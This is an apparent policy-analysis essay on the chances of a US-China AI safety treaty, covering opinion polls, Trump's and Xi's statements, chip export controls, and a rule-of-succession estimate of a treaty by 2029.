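American public opinion favours caution. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80 per cent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such rules, surveyed 2,000 American adults that autumn and found that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. These surveys came before the break-in, so support may be higher now. Neither included a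 question about whether Americans would accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres.

Popular support can also take years to influence a treaty. In 1982, large majorities of Americans told pollsters they wanted a freeze on nuclear weapons, and perhaps a million people marched for disarmament in New York. The first Soviet inspectors arrived in the United States six years later, after Gorbachev had come to power and changed Soviet policy.

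Trump has said different things to different audiences. He told reporters in September that "whoever wins with AI wins" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026), and on the day he endorsed minimum guardrails he also said he would not let strong regulation suppress the technology. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a similar contrast between his public statements and the first dialogue. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has been more consistent, writing that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). On this evidence, the current American government would accept limited arrangements with China but not an authority that could overrule it.

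Xi sounds more willing. At the White House he urged that AI stay "always under human control" (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’*, 2026). But this commits China to very little, and like Stalin's support for "strict international control" in 1946, it leaves open whether Xi would let inspectors in. According to Chow, former American officials support the dialogue partly because it would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This is sensible from Washington's point of view, but it gives Beijing a reason to disclose as little as possible.

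The two countries are also still competing over chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent said China had ordered few of the second-tier chips it was still allowed to buy, because it wanted to build its own. If so, Washington has less to offer in exchange for inspections.

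### Forecasts of a treaty

Most published forecasts of an AI treaty are expressed in words rather than numerical probabilities. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, considers a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but sees an opening for narrower cooperation on the most dangerous risks. After the September summit, analysts similarly told ABC News that substantial cooperation was unlikely soon, although modest steps could lead to closer ties. AI 2040 includes a US-China agreement as part of a plan it recommends, not as a prediction.

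The United States and China have had full diplomatic relations since 1979 and in those 48 years have never agreed on a bilateral treaty limiting their weapons. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has not happened yet, gives a rough starting estimate. The chance of such a treaty is 2 per cent in the next year, about 6 per cent within three years and 12.5 per cent within seven.

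That is probably too low. For most of those 48 years neither government was trying to negotiate such a treaty, whereas Trump and Xi have discussed AI at several meetings this year and will meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could quickly agree on definitions for the incident channel, or on joint tests of dangerous models. But the calculation counts any weapons treaty, however weak, and a treaty that put inspectors in both countries' data centres would be less likely. Even tripling the rough figure would put the chance of such a treaty by the end of 2029 at less than one in five.
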